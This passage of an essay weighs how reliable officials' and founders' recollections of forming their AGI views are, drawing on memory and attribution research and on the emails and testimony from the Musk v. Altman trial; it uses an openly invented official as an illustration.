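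A newer experiment gives a similar result. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, had students read an article that either supported or contradicted a belief they had reported in an earlier survey. According to Grand Valley State University's *Do you remember changing your mind*, the topics included whether spanking is effective, and students read the article two months after the survey. Students who read the opposing article moved towards the middle of a nine-point scale. When they tried to remember their old answer, they gave one much closer to their new view.

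People make the same mistake about opinions from years ago. The political scientist Gregory Markus (1986) used a long-running survey of Americans who had left high school in 1965, and of their parents. In 1982, respondents tried to recall the positions they had taken in 1973 on issues such as women's role in society and the rights of people accused of crimes. Their recollections were generally closer to their 1982 views than to their 1973 answers.

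People who were persuaded more effectively may have less to report about how it happened. Anna Reyes, the invented official, heard the case for racing to AGI at a dinner in March 2023 and came to believe it in late 2024. Asked about it in 2026, she might sincerely say that she had always thought AGI would decide the balance of power and that the dinner only gave her better arguments. If so, the interviewer would not think to ask what changed her mind.

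People who think of themselves as converts can make the opposite mistake. In 1984 Michael Conway and Michael Ross studied students who took a course in study skills. The course did little for their grades, but afterwards they remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. Students on the waiting list showed no such bias. People who call themselves "AGI-pilled" are describing a conversion, and they may exaggerate how sceptical they used to be. Andrej Karpathy remembers that GPT-3 changed his views, but he may remember the change as simpler than it was.

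### Remembering that one saw it coming

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think we expected an outcome all along once we know it. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty people felt before the event.

In the classic experiment on this, *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes of Nixon's 1972 trip to China, such as his meeting Mao Zedong at least once. They did the same for his trip to the Soviet Union. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to remember their estimates, or reconstruct any they had forgotten, and to say which outcomes they thought had happened.

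About two weeks after making their estimates, 67 percent of students tended to remember giving things they thought had happened higher odds than they really had. Among those asked after three to six months, 84 percent did, though the difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. On lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, a student who had given an outcome a 40 percent chance would remember saying about 69 percent if it happened and about 32 percent if it did not.

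The bias was therefore much weaker for things that hadn't happened. Language models improved enormously after 2020, so officials will tend to remember having expected that improvement. Someone who predicted in 2023 that AI would cause mass unemployment by 2025 is less likely to misremember that forecast in any particular direction.

Sullivan said that in 2022 "we had conviction" about AI, but hindsight could have exaggerated that memory, because the models released since then have made that conviction much easier to hold.

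Research has mostly confirmed hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs count more than 800 papers on it, and Groß and Bayen call it robust across many materials and tasks (*Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, 2021). Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler found it again when they asked people to remember their own earlier estimates (*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, 2022).

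A related experiment that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975 has replicated less well. In it, people learn an outcome and then say what odds they would have given it if they hadn't known. A database of replications lists one success and two failures (FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*). This matters because most officials never wrote down a forecast about AI, so they have to imagine what they would have said, as the people in the 1975 experiment did. Fischhoff and Beyth found a similar bias among students who had made no predictions before Nixon's trips, but they could only compare those students' answers with the typical answers of others.

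Hindsight can distort people's memories of what they thought about AGI even if nobody agrees that it has arrived. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (2023), Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur found that people's memories of their old estimates also shifted when they learned the facts about other items in the same domain. Three years of briefings on chips and models could therefore change what Reyes remembers thinking about AGI in 2023.

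### Keeping the idea and losing the source

In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss reported an experiment in which Yale students read articles on questions such as whether anyone could yet build a practical nuclear submarine. Some students were told that an article came from a trusted source, such as the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others that the same text came from a distrusted one, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately afterwards, a net 23 percent had moved towards the article's position when they trusted the source, compared with about 7 percent when they didn't. Four weeks later the trusted sources had lost their advantage, partly because students had become more willing to accept what the distrusted ones said.

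Psychologists call this delayed gain the sleeper effect, and later researchers often failed to find it. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín concluded that it does occur, but mainly when the arguments are strong and people learn only afterwards that they shouldn't trust the source. Reyes knew she was listening to the head of an AI company before he started talking, so she is less likely to show the effect than an official who reads an unsigned briefing, finds it persuasive and then learns that a company's lobbyist wrote it. That official might dismiss the briefing in March but be repeating its argument by September.

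People also mistake other people's ideas for their own. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy (1989) had small groups take turns naming members of categories, such as musical instruments. Later they asked each person to list the items they had contributed and then to think of new ones. Depending on the task, someone else had already given roughly 3 to 9 percent of the answers. Other laboratories have replicated this many times. Louisa-Jayne Stark, Timothy Perfect and Stephen Newstead (2005) found that people who had spent time improving someone else's idea were especially likely to claim it as their own a week later. Government staff improve other people's ideas as part of their job, when they redraft an outsider's paper and defend it to their colleagues.

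A 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson retell, suggests that people can use an idea without knowing where it came from. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they couldn't find the hardest solution, he walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. When asked how they got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging through trees.

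When Maier pressed them, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. He had also shown some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, before the real one. All of these people said the useless hint had helped and denied that the real one had. If Reyes read a forgettable memo in January and heard a famous scientist in February, she might say her view came from the scientist when it came from the memo.

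### Getting the date wrong

Officials often date their views by whether they formed them before or after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so a mistake of a few weeks can put a view on the wrong side of the release.

People often remember events as more recent than they were, an error researchers call telescoping. In a 1983 study, Elizabeth Loftus and Wesley Marburger asked some people whether anyone had committed a crime against them in the past six months. They asked others about the time since Mount St Helens erupted, which was about six months earlier. The people asked about the eruption reported fewer crimes, presumably because those asked about "six months" included some older ones.

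In a 2006 study by Steve Janssen, Antonio Chessa and Jaap Murre, people tended to date recent news events too early and those more than about three years old too late. By late 2026, someone recalling a conversation from October 2022 would therefore tend to date it too late, perhaps after the release of ChatGPT. Hindsight could have the opposite effect, by making them feel they had understood AI earlier than they did, but an interviewer cannot assume that the two errors cancel out.

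In Neisser's view, Dean made his mistake about the million dollars because he remembered 21 March as the day he lectured the president, and so moved Nixon's most damaging remarks to another day. He had not misjudged how much time had passed. An official with one famous meeting in her diary may move remarks in the other direction, attaching to that meeting things that people told her elsewhere.

### Not knowing one's own reasons

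Even if Reyes had perfect notes of every conversation, she might not know which one persuaded her. Nisbett and Wilson set up a table with four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

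Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows used a task closer to a real decision. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who hadn't seen the file, guessed how much such details would affect their own judgement.

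For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the women's explanations closely matched the real effects, with a correlation of 0.94. The outsiders did just as well, at 0.98. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the women's explanations matched the real effects poorly (correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11), and the outsiders did no better. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own judgments much as an outsider would, by asking what would plausibly cause them. They expect these explanations to become more stereotyped over time.

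That is a serious problem for interviews about AGI, because everybody already knows the plausible answers. Someone who says "I tried ChatGPT and realised everything would change" could be remembering what happened or giving the answer anyone would give. The experiment with the job applicant suggests a demanding test, which is whether officials' explanations are any more accurate than guesses by people who know only what job each official held and when.

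The stockings experiment is a poor model of how people come to believe in AGI, though, because a minister pays attention to what a chief executive tells her over dinner, whereas nobody pays attention to the position of a pair of stockings. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people go wrong mainly when they are asked about something they never paid attention to, because they then have to infer an answer instead of remembering it. Nisbett and Wilson say that people will be right when the real cause was noticeable and plausible. They also concede that some of their participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly.

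K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon also explain why a detailed answer is more convincing than a simple yes. If someone who has solved a puzzle says yes when asked whether they broke it into steps, they could be guessing. If they immediately describe particular steps that fit the other evidence, they are more likely to be remembering. Similarly, we learn little if Reyes says, "Yes, the meeting influenced me." We would learn more if she said that she had dismissed AGI until someone showed her how the error of language models fell as computing power increased, and that she had then asked her staff for the budget of a rival's laboratory, a request they may still have.

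Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about the stockings experiment. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection by arguing that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its causes, and introspection with retrospection. That may be a good defence of introspection, but it gives little support for relying on interviews about AGI, because they ask about causes and depend on retrospection.

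### Notes and rehearsed stories

Almost all of these experiments used students or passers-by. Officials and executives might do better because they have diaries, staff and archives, and the events matter to them. But Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from political experts over many years, reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that they too remembered giving higher odds to what had happened than they really had. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence has published a detailed account of the experiment on Nixon's trips. There is less evidence about professionals than one might expect. In *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, Rubin quotes Blank and colleagues, who wrote in 2026 that scientists had taken for granted that they misremember their own predictions.

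Notes help only if people look at them, and even then they leave gaps. Dean used newspaper cuttings to rebuild a sequence of events, but he still put Nixon's remarks on the wrong day.

Public figures often retell the same stories, which keeps them from forgetting but can change what they remember. In the experiments in *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories*, people read a story, wrote a letter recommending or complaining about one of its characters, and later remembered more of the details that suited their letter. Podcast hosts mostly ask about thoughts and feelings. The paper cites a 1994 study by Hashtroudi and colleagues in which people who answered such questions just after an event later recalled fewer objective details than people who answered questions about what they had seen and heard.

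When Dean repeated his account of the September meeting to Baker, he began "As I tried to describe in my statement", and Neisser suspects that he was remembering the statement rather than the meeting. Son has told the story of the microchip photograph many times, and Jaan Tallinn has often told his about Eliezer Yudkowsky. Someone who tells the same story in ten interviews has learned it well, but it may still be inaccurate. The earliest version is usually the most useful, because the memory had less time to change and the speaker had fewer audiences to please.

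A careful interview with Reyes could probably establish that conversations with company chiefs mattered to her, roughly what they argued, and whether she trusted them, because these things came up repeatedly and she cared about them at the time. She is much less likely to know whether the dinner was in March or May, which words the executive used, or whether she had already read the argument in a paper she has since forgotten. Her confidence about those details is poor evidence that she is right, as Dean's was when he described the president rolling back his chair.

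## Do people give themselves too much credit?

Self-serving attribution is the tendency to explain good outcomes by one's own qualities and efforts, and bad outcomes by circumstances or other people. It differs from forgetting and hindsight, which can mislead people who have nothing to gain from their story, and it can happen even when someone remembers everything correctly. Several true facts may help to explain an outcome, and people tend to pick the ones that suit them. They may well believe the explanation they give.

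If the chip restrictions that Anna Reyes signed come to look far-sighted, she will be inclined to say that she saw the importance of AGI for herself. If they come to look like an expensive mistake, she will be more inclined to mention how persuasive the executive was at dinner. The interviewer would hear a different account of the same dinner's influence depending on how the restrictions turned out.

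### How strong is the tendency?

In 2004 Amy Mezulis and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 266 studies in which people explained good and bad events. On average, people attributed good events to themselves more than bad ones, by 0.96 standard deviations, which is a large effect in psychology. If we picked one person's explanation of a success and another's explanation of a failure at random, the first person would take more responsibility about three times in four. The effect was 1.05 in American samples and 0.30 in Asian ones. Most of the people who have spoken publicly about how they came to their views of AGI are American.

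Executives show the same pattern when they explain company results. In 181 letters to shareholders from 1972 and 1974, James Bettman and Barton Weitz (1983) found that executives blamed outside causes they couldn't control for bad results more often than they credited such causes for good ones. But Bettman and Weitz couldn't tell whether the executives were protecting themselves. Companies plan to succeed, so it is reasonable to credit the plan when they do and to look for something unexpected when they don't.

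Executives sometimes accept blame as well as credit. Gerald Salancik and James Meindl (1984) found that managers of companies with erratic results claimed more responsibility for both good and bad years than other managers did. Apparently they would rather look responsible for a bad year than look as though they had no control.

People can also claim too much credit because they remember their own work best. In 1979 Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked married couples how much each partner contributed to household activities. In most couples the two estimates added up to more than 100 percent. Partners overclaimed even for things like starting arguments, so they weren't just trying to look good. In the same way, several founders of one company could each sincerely claim most of the credit for it.

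### What Musk told the court

The founding of OpenAI is a good case to check, because its founders fought a lawsuit over it and had to hand over their emails. In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The three men had helped found it as a nonprofit in 2015, and Musk accused the other two of betraying its mission to enrich themselves. By the time the case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026, Musk had a competing company, xAI, and was seeking about $150 billion from OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. Brockman had a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $30 billion.

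Musk, the first witness, testified that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'", according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026). Page co-founded Google, and by "speciesist" he meant someone who cares more about humans than about AI. Musk also said, "I came up with the idea, the name, recruited the key people", and added that he had taught them everything he knew and provided all the initial funding.

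The first of these statements credits somebody else's insult, but it is still self-serving. Musk casts himself as the man who stood up for humanity, which is how he wanted the jury to see him. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) contrasts this account with OpenAI's argument that Musk was content with a for-profit OpenAI when he thought he could control it.

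### The idea, the name and the people

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought almost certainly not. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", with some kind of nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

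Altman followed up on 24 June with a plan for a lab that would build "the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. The lab would start with seven to ten people, and Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other wealthy technologists would govern it. Musk answered, "Agree on all." *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' released emails, includes both exchanges, and Tech Emails, an online archive, lists them among the trial documents.

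The earliest written proposal therefore came from Altman, and it already included the nonprofit and the aim of beating Google. That doesn't prove the idea was his. Musk testified that in 2015 he had many dinners with people who were talking about AI safety, including Altman. Altman's June email mentions a letter about regulation as though Musk already knew of it, so the two had evidently been talking. Musk could have complained about Google over dinner, and Altman could have put Musk's idea in an email a week later.

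The emails do correct the published story, though. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) is an extract from a biography for which Musk gave extensive interviews. In it, Musk warns President Obama about AI in May 2015, sees that Obama won't act, and then turns to Altman. A reader would assume that Musk approached Altman.

Musk gave two accounts of the origin of OpenAI's name on the same day, both reported in *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle* (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026). He claimed the name as his own. He also said that it came out of discussions with Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the researcher who became OpenAI's chief scientist, and that "OpenAI" was the option he thought made sense.

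The emails fit the more modest version better. On 22 November 2015 Brockman told Musk that he, Altman and Sutskever were thinking about new names, and asked for suggestions. That month Musk proposed "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind, Google's AI lab. According to Hayden Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Altman proposed "Axon" or something related to Alan Turing. By 8 December Musk was using "OpenAI" in a draft of the announcement, but none of these emails shows who thought of it.

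At least two people claimed to have recruited Sutskever. Musk testified that he lured Sutskever from Google, and that Page never spoke to Musk again as a result. According to Local News Matters, Brockman testified that Sutskever kept agreeing to leave Google and then wavering, until Brockman pressed him and got a final yes by text message. On 11 December, the day of the launch, Musk emailed Altman, "Has Ilya come back with a solid yes?" Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word.

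Musk was clearly pushing hard, since he offered to phone any recruit who seemed uncertain. But if he had secured Sutskever's agreement himself, he wouldn't have needed to ask. His involvement may even have made that agreement harder to get. KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial quote a November 2015 text message in which Sutskever worried that the work would become very stressful with Musk paying for it.

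Musk's claim about the money is closer to the truth but still exaggerated, unless "initial" means only the first few months. In November 2017 Brockman took notes on a conversation in which Musk complained that he had not expected to provide 70 percent of the cash.

Even so, Musk did a great deal for OpenAI. In November 2015 he told Brockman to announce a commitment of $1 billion rather than $100 million, and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. Hayden Field, who reviewed the exhibits, concludes that Musk largely drafted OpenAI's mission. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman agreed under cross-examination that Musk had been one of the country's most respected innovators at the time, while Altman's own success had been only modest.

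Altman had gone further in private, texting Musk in February 2023, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you" (quoted in *Musk vs. Altman*, Roytburg, 2026). He was trying to calm Musk down, since he also wrote that it hurt when Musk attacked OpenAI in public. But he was already conceding, a year before the lawsuit, that OpenAI had needed Musk, and the evidence for that is much better than the evidence for Musk's claim to have had the idea.

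### The quarrel with Larry Page

Whether Page insulted Musk, whether the insult formed Musk's view of AGI, and whether it led to OpenAI are separate questions.

Page almost certainly did call Musk "specieist". The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, described the accusation in *Life 3.0* (2017), in his account of a long debate about AI between the two men at a party in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. Tegmark isn't neutral, because Musk had given his institute $10 million in January 2015, but he wrote this seven years before Musk's lawsuit. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), which drew on interviews with two of the guests, also places the quarrel in July 2015, at a party for Musk's birthday. None of these accounts gives Page's side.

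Isaacson puts the same quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013. They could easily have had the argument more than once, since Isaacson writes that Musk raised the dangers of AI with Page almost obsessively in late-night conversations. But Tegmark gives an exact day and published his account within about two years of it. In court, Musk also dated the exchange to 2015, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.

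Musk had been worried about AI for years before the insult, as his June 2014 remarks to CNBC about DeepMind show, so the insult didn't form his view of AGI. That October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". He had also stopped trusting Page's judgement before the party. Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk, published two months earlier, in May 2015, quotes him as saying that Page "could produce something evil by accident".

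The worry may have come from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Isaacson, like Metz and colleagues, describes a conversation between Hassabis and Musk in about 2012, in the canteen of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk said that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth, and Hassabis suggested adding superintelligent machines to the list of dangers. In Isaacson's account, Musk then said nothing for almost a minute. He invested $5 million in DeepMind soon afterwards.

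Hassabis told Isaacson about the visit, and the story reflects well on Hassabis. Musk comes off better in his own testimony, where he said that he had realised in the 1990s that AI could either make everyone prosperous or "kill us all". Both men may be remembering correctly, since Musk could have had the thought as a student and not taken it seriously until 2012. A letter or an essay from the 1990s would help confirm his account. The investment is firmer evidence than either recollection, and it preceded the party by more than a year.

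The timing also counts against the claim that the insult caused OpenAI. Altman had proposed the lab almost eight weeks before the party, and Musk had agreed to the plan more than three weeks before it. If Isaacson's date is right, the insult came first, but two years before the lab. In between, Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, telling Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", and then held dinners about AI safety.

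The quarrel could still have made Musk more committed. In May he thought the idea was probably worth a conversation, and by November he was writing that he "can't be lukewarm about this". But people usually become keener on a project as it becomes real. Musk also had another reason to be angry that summer. On 14 August he hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board, which Isaacson says he dismissed as worthless. To separate the effect of the quarrel from these other causes, we would need something Musk wrote about Page in late July or August 2015.

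Musk's writing at the time suggests a different main fear. The founders' published emails from 2015 name Google and DeepMind as rivals and don't mention the quarrel. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship." This is a clear statement of the strategic view of AGI, centred on Demis Hassabis.

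In April 2016, less than a year after the party, a *New York Times* reporter asked for Musk's response to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called fears about AI hysterical. Musk emailed his chief of staff that it was wise to make sure no single company or person controlled AI's power. "That is why we created OpenAI," he wrote. Altman had given the same reason in May 2015, and it probably explains OpenAI's founding better than the insult does.

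### What a trial adds, and what it distorts

Musk admitted under oath that at least one of his public claims was wrong. In 2023 he posted on Twitter that he had donated $100 million to OpenAI. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt read out Musk's earlier sworn statement that he had contributed $38 million. Musk said, "I was mistaken." A podcast host probably would not have had that figure.

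Disclosure of documents probably helped more than the oath. Musk testified that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit company and chose not to. But on 20 November 2015 he had written to Altman, "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company). *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that when Savitt questioned him about his emails from before the founding, Musk replied that the questions were "designed to trick me".

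Disclosure also brought out Brockman's private journal. In August 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?", which he is unlikely to have volunteered in an interview. The entries the two sides fought over date from 2017, so they are evidence about the later struggle for control rather than the founding. But one entry from that November bears on what Musk believed. After talking to Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, about why Musk wouldn't risk his own fortune on the lab, Brockman wrote, "if he really thinks that AGI is gonna happen first", then "why not?"

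The question may have been Zilis's or Brockman's own. Either way, it shows that someone who knew Musk well wondered how strongly he held the belief. It is weak evidence that he didn't hold it, since he might have believed in AGI and doubted that OpenAI could build it first. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had put a similar question to Altman: "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals and how his thinking had changed over time. All three would be very good interview questions. Hayden Field reports that Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

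A lawsuit also distorts the evidence, because each side publishes what helps it. Musk's lawyers quoted him as insisting in 2017 that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed more of Brockman's notes of that call, in which Musk asked how to move from a nonprofit to something philanthropic that was also some kind of corporation. OpenAI has also quoted selectively. For November 2015, OpenAI (2024) quotes only Musk's doubts about the nonprofit, but a trial exhibit includes another email from that month in which he suggested an "independent, pure play 501c3", a type of American charity.

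The legal claims also influenced what witnesses talked about and the words they used. Musk was suing over a breach of charitable trust, and he repeatedly called OpenAI a charity. Dawn noted that the word doesn't appear in the 2015 post announcing OpenAI. Reports of his cross-examination focus on money, the for-profit plans and Tesla, because these mattered to the claims. Nobody seems to have asked him how an insult in July could explain a proposal from May.

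Preparing for a trial gives witnesses a chance to rehearse as well. Musk told the jury, "I was a fool who provided them free funding", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. He had used almost the same words in a September 2017 email that was an exhibit in the trial. The email shows that he felt this way at the time. His testimony adds little further evidence, because he and his lawyers had reviewed the documents by then.

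During the trial Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported. The nine jurors didn't have to decide whom to believe, because on 18 May 2026 they found, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict doesn't settle who thought of OpenAI, whether Musk's account of Page was honest, or where any of the founders got their views of AGI.

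### When the story flatters the speaker

One sign of a self-serving account is that it leaves out other people. The best check is to ask everyone involved, separately, how much of the credit is theirs and see whether the shares add up to more than 100 percent, as they did for Ross and Sicoly's couples. Another sign is that the account suits the speaker's current needs. Musk gave one explanation in April 2016, when he had no lawsuit to win, so it is more useful than his testimony.

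We should also be wary when someone recounts a belief that built up over years as a single scene with a good line in it, or claims an early insight that nobody wrote down. Admitting a fault doesn't prove that a speaker is being candid. Musk, for example, called himself a fool, which helped his case that the others had deceived him.

Interests can be less obvious outside a courtroom. Rishi Sunak has taken paid roles with AI companies since leaving office, and advocates may want to show their donors that they changed a minister's mind. Such interests give people a reason to tell a certain story even if it is false. Their account may still be true, but it is weaker evidence than the same account from someone with nothing to gain.

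People interviewed about important decisions often did play an important part in them. Musk's claim that OpenAI needed him is as flattering as his claim that he thought of the idea for it, but Altman, his opponent, had conceded in writing that OpenAI needed him. If Reyes says that she understood the importance of AGI before anyone else in her ministry, she is praising herself, but somebody there had to be first, and it may have been her. A dated memo could show that it was, as could a colleague who disliked her but remembers her often talking about AGI.

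## Do officials understate the part played by advocates?

Sam Altman has publicly credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with getting people interested in AGI, but few officials have said anything similar about a campaigner. They freely mention technical results, demonstrations, their own staff and company chiefs, who also try to persuade governments. Their accounts leave out the nonprofits that warn about AI and the foundations that fund them. Those groups may have had little influence, but officials may also prefer not to name them, or may not know that an idea began with them.

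### Why an official might leave an advocate out

Officials want to look as though they make up their own minds. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*) that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped set up. Senator Richard Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was working on his plan to license AI companies, but said Blumenthal "makes his own, independent decisions on policy". Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said Heinrich "is the decider".

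Almost any senator's office would say this to a reporter asking about a conflict of interest, so we can't infer from it how much the fellows mattered. But the article does add a possible source for Blumenthal's views. A fellow who had come to Congress straight from OpenAI was already in his office eleven months before he heard from company insiders at the September 2024 hearing.

Association with these groups has also become embarrassing. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and whose best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud. Laurie Clarke's September 2023 Politico article was headlined "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, another Politico piece, cites observers who think the movement has become "a cult obsessed with the coming AI doomsday". The Daily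 Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* has a similar tone, and David Sacks used "doomer" as an insult while he worked in the White House. Even without such insults, an official might rather cite an argument than the group that made it. Andrew Rich, whose book on American think tanks draws on 135 interviews, argues that officials trust experts less because many think tanks are obviously ideological.

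Most of this hostility dates from after November 2022, when Bankman-Fried's company collapsed. An official who took advice from these groups in 2021 had little reason to hide it then, but would have had more reason to leave it out of an interview in 2025. Anything such officials said about their sources before the collapse would be especially useful.

Some people who advise officials ask for their advice to be kept private. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who had worked in the Biden White House, emailed a proposal for licensing AI to several people in a network of policy groups. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients of the email to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND told Politico that the proposal was not yet final, which may well be true. But if Alstott made the same request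 of the congressional staff, they had a good reason not to say where they had read the idea.

The rules of a meeting can also lead officials to understate the part advocates played. On 18 September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that works on science and security, held a forum on AGI in the US Capitol with the Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's organisation. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) puts attendance at about 80, including two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. The organisers used the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. An official whose mind changed that day could therefore credit "experts" but not name the speaker responsible.

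The published report also follows the rule. It records that participants thought advanced AI could threaten national security even if nobody knows when it will arrive, and that some warned against treating competition with China as a simple race to AGI. It doesn't identify which officials agreed or show whether any of them changed their minds that day. Lieu, at least, was already concerned, since he had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in 2023.

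An official can also leave out an advocate she has never heard of. Suppose an aide to Anna Reyes, the invented official, goes to a forum like this one, finds one speaker convincing and puts the speaker's argument in a memo. Reyes reads the memo and believes it. If an interviewer asks who persuaded her, she will truthfully name her aide.

### Whether officials can trace their ideas

In 1975 Nathan Caplan, Andrea Morrison and Russell Stambaugh published a study of how 204 senior officials in the US executive branch used social science. The officials gave several hundred examples, but they had often used research to understand a problem in general rather than to settle a particular decision. *When Do Environmental Decision Makers Use Social Science* (Romsdahl 2005), a review of such studies, lists theirs among those that show this "enlightenment" role. Caplan and his colleagues thought that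 an official who had absorbed an idea from research would struggle to cite it, because he would have to separate it from everything else he knew.

Carol Weiss's *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980) gives the best evidence of how hard it is for officials to trace where their ideas came from. She and two colleagues asked 155 senior people in American mental health agencies whether and how they consciously used social science in making decisions. Half described general uses, such as keeping up with the field. Another 10 percent said they used it but couldn't describe how, and 22 percent said they didn't use it consciously, though many suspected it had shaped their thinking. A further 11 percent said they never used it. Only 7 percent described a specific use, even though the interviewers pressed respondents to a degree "verging on nagging". One official said it was "very difficult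 for me to sort out where I got this information".

Weiss used the term "knowledge creep" for the way ideas from research reach officials through reading, meetings and conversation, and mix with what they know from experience. Many of the officials she studied also disliked the word "decision". They drafted, advised and commented, and policy took shape through small steps in many offices. They were therefore unsure both where their ideas had come from and what those ideas had changed.

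Weiss's officials had no reason to hide their sources, and most of them respected research and probably wanted to seem well read. If only 7 percent of them could link a study to something they had done, an official who doesn't mention an advocate may not know that the advocate influenced them. We shouldn't apply that figure to AGI, because deciding that a technology will settle the balance of power is more memorable than reading about outpatient care. But most officials have heard about AI from many people over several years, and Weiss's officials lost track of their sources under the same conditions.

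Pressing officials to name a source may not reveal what influenced them. When Weiss's team asked for a study that had been useful, 72 percent of officials named one, but some just took a title from the bookshelf. Officials also choose sources to suit their audience. About 15 percent said they looked for research to support an argument, and one explained that "the one time where I give a damn about references is Congressional". An official may cite a source in a speech because she thinks it will convince her listeners, as when Jim Mattis quoted Henry Kissinger to President Trump.

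People also see bias in others more readily than in themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) found that Stanford students thought they were less prone to common biases than the average American. In another of their studies, participants compared themselves with their peers, mostly favourably, and then read that people tend to overrate themselves. Only about a quarter admitted that they might have done so.

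Pronin later found, with Jonah Berger and Sarah Molouki (2007), that people think they conform less than others do. People judge others by what they do, but look into their own thoughts for signs of conformity and find none. In an experiment by Geoffrey Cohen (2003), students' support for a welfare policy depended mostly on which party they thought had backed it. The students said the policy's details had mattered more to them, but expected other people to follow their party.

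An official could sincerely say that she had relied on the evidence while lobbyists had influenced her colleagues. Several of the national-security practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey worried that policymakers relied too much on industry, but we don't know how many would have said the same of themselves. An interviewer could instead ask officials about their colleagues. They would probably be more forthcoming, but they might assume that anyone who met a lobbyist took the lobbyist's advice.

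### Advocates who claim too much

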